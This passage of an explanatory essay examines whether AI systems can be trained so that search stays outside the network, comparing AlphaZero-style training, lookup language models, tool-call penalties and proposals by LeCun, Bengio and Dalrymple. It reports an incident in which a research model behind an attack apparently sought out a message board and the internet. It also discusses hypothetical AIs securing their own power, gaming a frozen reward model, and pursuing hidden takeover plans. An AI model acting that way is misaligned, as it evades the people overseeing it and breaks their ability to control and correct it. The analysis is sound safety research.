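It is also uncertain what in training caused the behaviour. OpenAI reports that the internal research model behind much of the attack had trained during a period when agents had accidental access to an earlier message board and the internet. That experience may have taught the model to look for both again, but the timing alone doesn't establish this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question METR wants these investigations to answer is whether developers can trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it.

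## How could a system be trained so that search stays outside, and at what cost?

AlphaZero runs a search outside its network, but its training loss rewards the network for predicting the search's results. Developers who want search to stay outside could keep the tree search and change what the network learns from. They could also limit how much the network can compute or, for language models, change how training treats tools. Each option has drawbacks, and no one has yet shown that any of them reduces search inside a network.

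### Training a game player without the search's answers

The most direct change is to delete the policy term from AlphaZero's loss. Training then no longer pushes the network to predict, in one forward pass, the result of a search with 800 simulations.

Without that term, the search also loses the policy network that narrows its choice of moves. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so trying every move and every reply takes 35 + 35² = 1,260 simulations, more than AlphaZero's 800. If the search followed only three moves in each position, 800 simulations would get past the fifth ply. The search could still use the evaluator to drop bad moves, but only after trying each one once. Hand-written rules, such as looking at captures first, would recover some of the loss.

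Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero networks did worse without deep search results to learn from. But those networks were playing without search, and a network that can do less alone is partly the aim here. Their scores don't measure how much strength the whole system, network and planner together, would lose.

Deleting the policy term leaves an evaluator trained only on final results, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019. But the results still depend on search if both players searched during the training games. Suppose that half the positions of some kind contain a winning six-move combination and the other half are lost. (The numbers are invented.) Players who search find the combination 95% of the time and otherwise lose, so those positions have an average result of 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90, while the lost ones average −1. An evaluator that can't tell them apart does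 best by predicting the midpoint, which adds this much to its average squared error:

$$\left(\frac{0.90 - (-1)}{2}\right)^2 = 0.90$$

If the training games come from players who don't search and find the combination only 20% of the time, the average result is −0.60 and the added error is 0.04. Looking ahead would then reduce the evaluator's error by much less.

However, this evaluator learns how positions turn out under weak play. It rates a winning position at −0.60, and a search that stops halfway through the combination will rely on that score. Kong and colleagues' Connect Four programs had a similar problem. The calculation also covers only incentives, not what a network would learn.

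### Keeping the evaluator shallow

Making the evaluator small, with few layers, limits how much search it can do internally, whatever the training rewards, because a feed-forward network can do only about as many sequential search steps as it has layers. None of the other changes to training and design considered here sets such a limit.

The limit holds only if the network can't reuse its layers. The Sokoban network that learned to plan has only three layers, but it reuses them. A shallow evaluator should therefore have no loops and no memory between calls.

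Stockfish shows that a small evaluator can work very well in chess when written code plays out most captures first. The same approach could help elsewhere if programmers can identify the short calculations that a network would otherwise learn, then write them as code.

But extra search doesn't always make up for a weak network, as Husna and Müller found with hard Go endgames. Stockfish also depends on a world model that is exact and very fast. A program planning a product launch has no such model, and a tiny evaluator would probably judge its plans badly.

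### Leaving looked-up facts out of the loss

For language models, the closest equivalent to deleting the policy term from AlphaZero's loss is to leave a tool's results out of the training loss. The best evidence that this changes what a model learns is about learning facts rather than learning to search.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to look up facts in a database. They first had another model mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which produced a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, and August 15, 1769.

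In the training text, a lookup appears just before the fact. The model learns to write the query, and the value then appears in the text before the sentence continues. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in \text{train}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where "train" covers every token except the returned values and the marker that closes the lookup. The date also appears in the original sentence, and the loss does include it there. But by then the model can copy it from the lookup a few words earlier, so it has little reason to memorize it.

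Zhao and colleagues compared these models with others of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. One test had the models complete short factual statements, and counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the first five they wrote. The last column shows what the lookup models could do with the database switched off:

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary training | Lookups, database on | Lookups, database off |
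|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.2% | 54.6% | 32.0% |
| 176 million | 46.3% | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| 355 million | 44.9% | 58.7% | 36.4% |
| 382 million | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |

With the database off, the lookup models completed 19% to 26% fewer statements correctly than the ordinary models. This suggests their weights stored less, but the test isn't a precise measure of storage. A model can get some answers right from context, such as the profession of someone the sentence has already described. A lookup model might also do badly because it was trained to rely on the database.

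In written biographies, the reference source supported 20.6% to 31.9% of the lookup models' claims when the database was on, compared with 10.1% to 14.4% of the ordinary models' claims. With the database off, two of the four lookup models did slightly better than their ordinary counterparts and two did worse.

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence about where facts are stored. Zhao and colleagues trained models on invented facts about fictional authors and tracked how well the models predicted the values in those facts. The models quickly became good at this with ordinary training, but stayed bad at it when the loss left the values out. Deleting entries from the database also made a model forget those facts without retraining and without harming its other abilities.

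The lookup models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general language tests, so the drawbacks were mostly in other areas. A model with 8 billion weights, about 20 times the size of the largest model trained, had to annotate all the training text. Every query adds tokens. The lookup can also return the wrong thing, because it matches queries to entries only approximately. In one sample biography of a footballer, the model's query was for the year he joined a club, but the lookup returned the club's name and the model still wrote "2013". The method covers only simple facts about people, places and things.

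### Why search is harder to move out than facts

Developers can leave facts out of the loss because facts occupy particular words. For example, another model can find "August 15, 1769" in a sentence and mark it for exclusion. This method doesn't work for look-ahead in a forward pass, because look-ahead doesn't correspond to any words in the training text.

When developers train a language model to use a planner, they can leave the planner's output out of the training targets, so the model isn't directly trained to predict it. But the model still has to choose which goal to send to the planner, and it may choose better if it can foresee what the planner will do. Training on those choices could therefore still reward look-ahead.

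When a system can look up an entry in a database, a memorized copy in the network's weights is nearly useless. A tree search, however, can make look-ahead inside the evaluator more useful. In the extended toy model, lookup is the simple case, where outside help replaces work inside the network.

Knowing Napoleon's date of birth helps with very few other predictions, but a general ability to compare options could help with thousands of tasks. A network may therefore still learn that ability even if one task stops rewarding it. Facts are also easier to test for than search. Researchers can switch off the database and ask the network a question, but a network that plays well without its tree search may be using either internal look-ahead or learned patterns.

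### Letting models call tools freely

Developers can also choose not to penalize tool calls. A penalty encourages a model to do the tool's work itself, as AdaTIR showed. Leaving it out avoids that effect but doesn't encourage the model to compute less internally.

Keeping search outside makes answers slower and sometimes less reliable. In Fang and Sun's tests of models with 3 billion weights, the version without a penalty made 2.52 calls per AIME 2024 problem and solved 26.3%, while the penalized version made 1.63 calls and solved 29.2%. In one example, the model without a penalty called an equation solver that returned an error, then tried an irrelevant search and got the answer wrong. The penalized model solved the same problem by writing out the algebra.

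A compromise would be to penalize only calls whose result the model has already written, such as multiplying 4 by 2 after stating that the answer is 8. This would remove some waste without encouraging the model to do new calculations itself, but developers would need a reliable way to detect the redundant calls.

### Three proposals for redesigning the whole system

Three larger proposals divide the work between learned and written parts more deliberately. Yann LeCun has described an architecture for autonomous AI built around a planner. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, which would answer questions without having goals. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose using a program to check an AI's behaviour against a formal specification. As published, none is a finished system; the first is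 a sketch, the second a research plan and the third a framework.

| | Where the search is | What scores the options | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | An explicit planner | A fixed cost module and a learned critic | In the cost module |
| Scientist AI | Largely replaced by a trained network, with optional search when it answers | Learned estimates of probability | None is intended; the user asks a question |
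| World model with a verifier | Anywhere, including inside the AI | A verifier, which accepts or rejects | In the AI's task, within limits set by the specification |

### LeCun's planner and Byrnes's objection

In LeCun's architecture, a learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the planner searches for actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost comes from a fixed *intrinsic cost* module, which scores how bad a state is, much as pain or hunger does in an animal. A trained *critic* estimates the intrinsic cost of states further in the future.

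LeCun expects this design to make AI controllable. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objects that nobody knows what to put in the cost module. LeCun's suggestions include hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at human joy. But hunger, meaning a drive to avoid running out of power, would give the system a reason to secure its own supply, even against people's wishes.

Human joy is even harder to write as a formula. Byrnes imagines programmers training a model on people's ratings of video and then freezing it inside the cost module. Freezing the model stops it from drifting but also preserves its errors, and the planner searches for states that the model scores too favourably. In one of his examples, the AI finds that films of happy people score well, starts editing its own films, and discovers textures that improve the score further. The critic can also err when it evaluates plans unlike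 anything in its experience.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds with changes to the architecture that might address these problems. It also suggests that the design is worth studying even if nobody builds it, because researchers can practise finding flaws in alignment proposals written by AI.

The architecture makes search inside the networks less necessary but doesn't prevent it. A commenter on Byrnes's objection expected the critic and the part that proposes actions to develop planning abilities of their own. Byrnes thinks a hidden planner is unlikely in this kind of system. He worries more about the visible planner, which could cause a disaster even if every part worked as designed. If developers also trained a network to copy the planner's choices to save time, they would bring back the pressure that AlphaZero's loss creates.

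### Scientist AI

Scientist AI has two main parts. Its world model proposes theories that explain the data, and favours those that are short and fit well. Its *inference machine*, a neural network, estimates the probability that an answer *Y* to a question *X* is correct. Ideally, that probability is an average over all the theories *T*, weighted by how likely each one is given the data *D*:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

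Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 40% chance that an action will cause harm while the other gives 0%. The average is 20%, so a safety filter with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that had settled on the theory predicting no harm would allow it. Bengio and colleagues think this averaging would make it harder for a planner to exploit mistakes in any one theory.

Calculating the average exactly would take far too long, so the inference machine learns to approximate it from examples that the world model generates. This is called *amortized inference*, because most of the computation happens once, during training. This training moves the results of a slow calculation into a network's weights, much as AlphaZero's training does. Code can add more computation when a question arrives, which Bengio and colleagues compare to AlphaGo's tree search.

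The proposal therefore tries to keep the network from preferring some outcomes in the world over others, not to keep search out of the weights. Under the training objective, each consistent question has one correct answer, and the network isn't rewarded for affecting the world. The system also starts afresh with every question, so it has no memory in which to keep a long-term plan.

Bengio and colleagues add that a theory with a hidden agenda would have to be longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so 10 extra bits divide it by 1,024. However, this penalty applies to the theories, not to what the inference machine computes in its weights. They also argue that planning a takeover would use up computation the network needs for accurate answers. This is a reason not to expect planning irrelevant to the question, but look-ahead that improves the answers would still be useful.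 For example, the network might well look ahead to predict a strong chess player's next move.

The guarantee of a single correct answer also holds only for a perfectly trained network, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network won't be trained perfectly. As of early 2025, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a safety filter, but the filter could retain any search that model has already learned.

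Users could turn even a perfect Scientist AI into an agent by writing code that sets a goal, repeatedly queries the AI for what an agent would do to reach that goal, and carries out each answer.

### World models with verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues add three parts around the AI without restricting how developers build or train the AI itself. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

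One of their examples is translating a program from C to Rust. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier has to show that both programs do the same thing and that the new one is free of certain kinds of security flaws. The proof is equally good whether the language model searched in its text, in its activations or not at all.

The proof is only as good as the world model, however. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

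$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 1,000 steps, that is 90% if ε is 0.0001 but only 37% if ε is 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI would need an accurate model to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so people might be able to build one too. Where people can't predict human behaviour, the verifier could check every behaviour in a broad set.

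The specification can also leave something out. If many plans pass the check, the AI still chooses among them, and an AI with its own objective could choose the plan that best serves that objective. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong planners make small errors in a specification more dangerous. They require specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

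Proving things about software has taken a lot of expert work, which proponents of this approach hope AI will take over. That hope looks more realistic in 2026, now that programs like the one by Moalla and colleagues can solve almost all of PutnamBench. But being good at proving theorems doesn't solve the problem of how to define harm or model an economy. The approach is most practical for narrow tasks, such as making a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain pathogens.

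The framework limits what an AI can do with search inside its network, but doesn't prevent that search or make it less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the stricter option of replacing a neural network with ordinary code that a program can verify. AI systems might write this code, or researchers might extract it from a trained network. Any search would then be in readable code, because no network would remain. Taufeeque and colleagues' work on the Sokoban network suggests that extraction could take a lot of effort, since explaining much of the planning in even a three-layer network took a detailed study.
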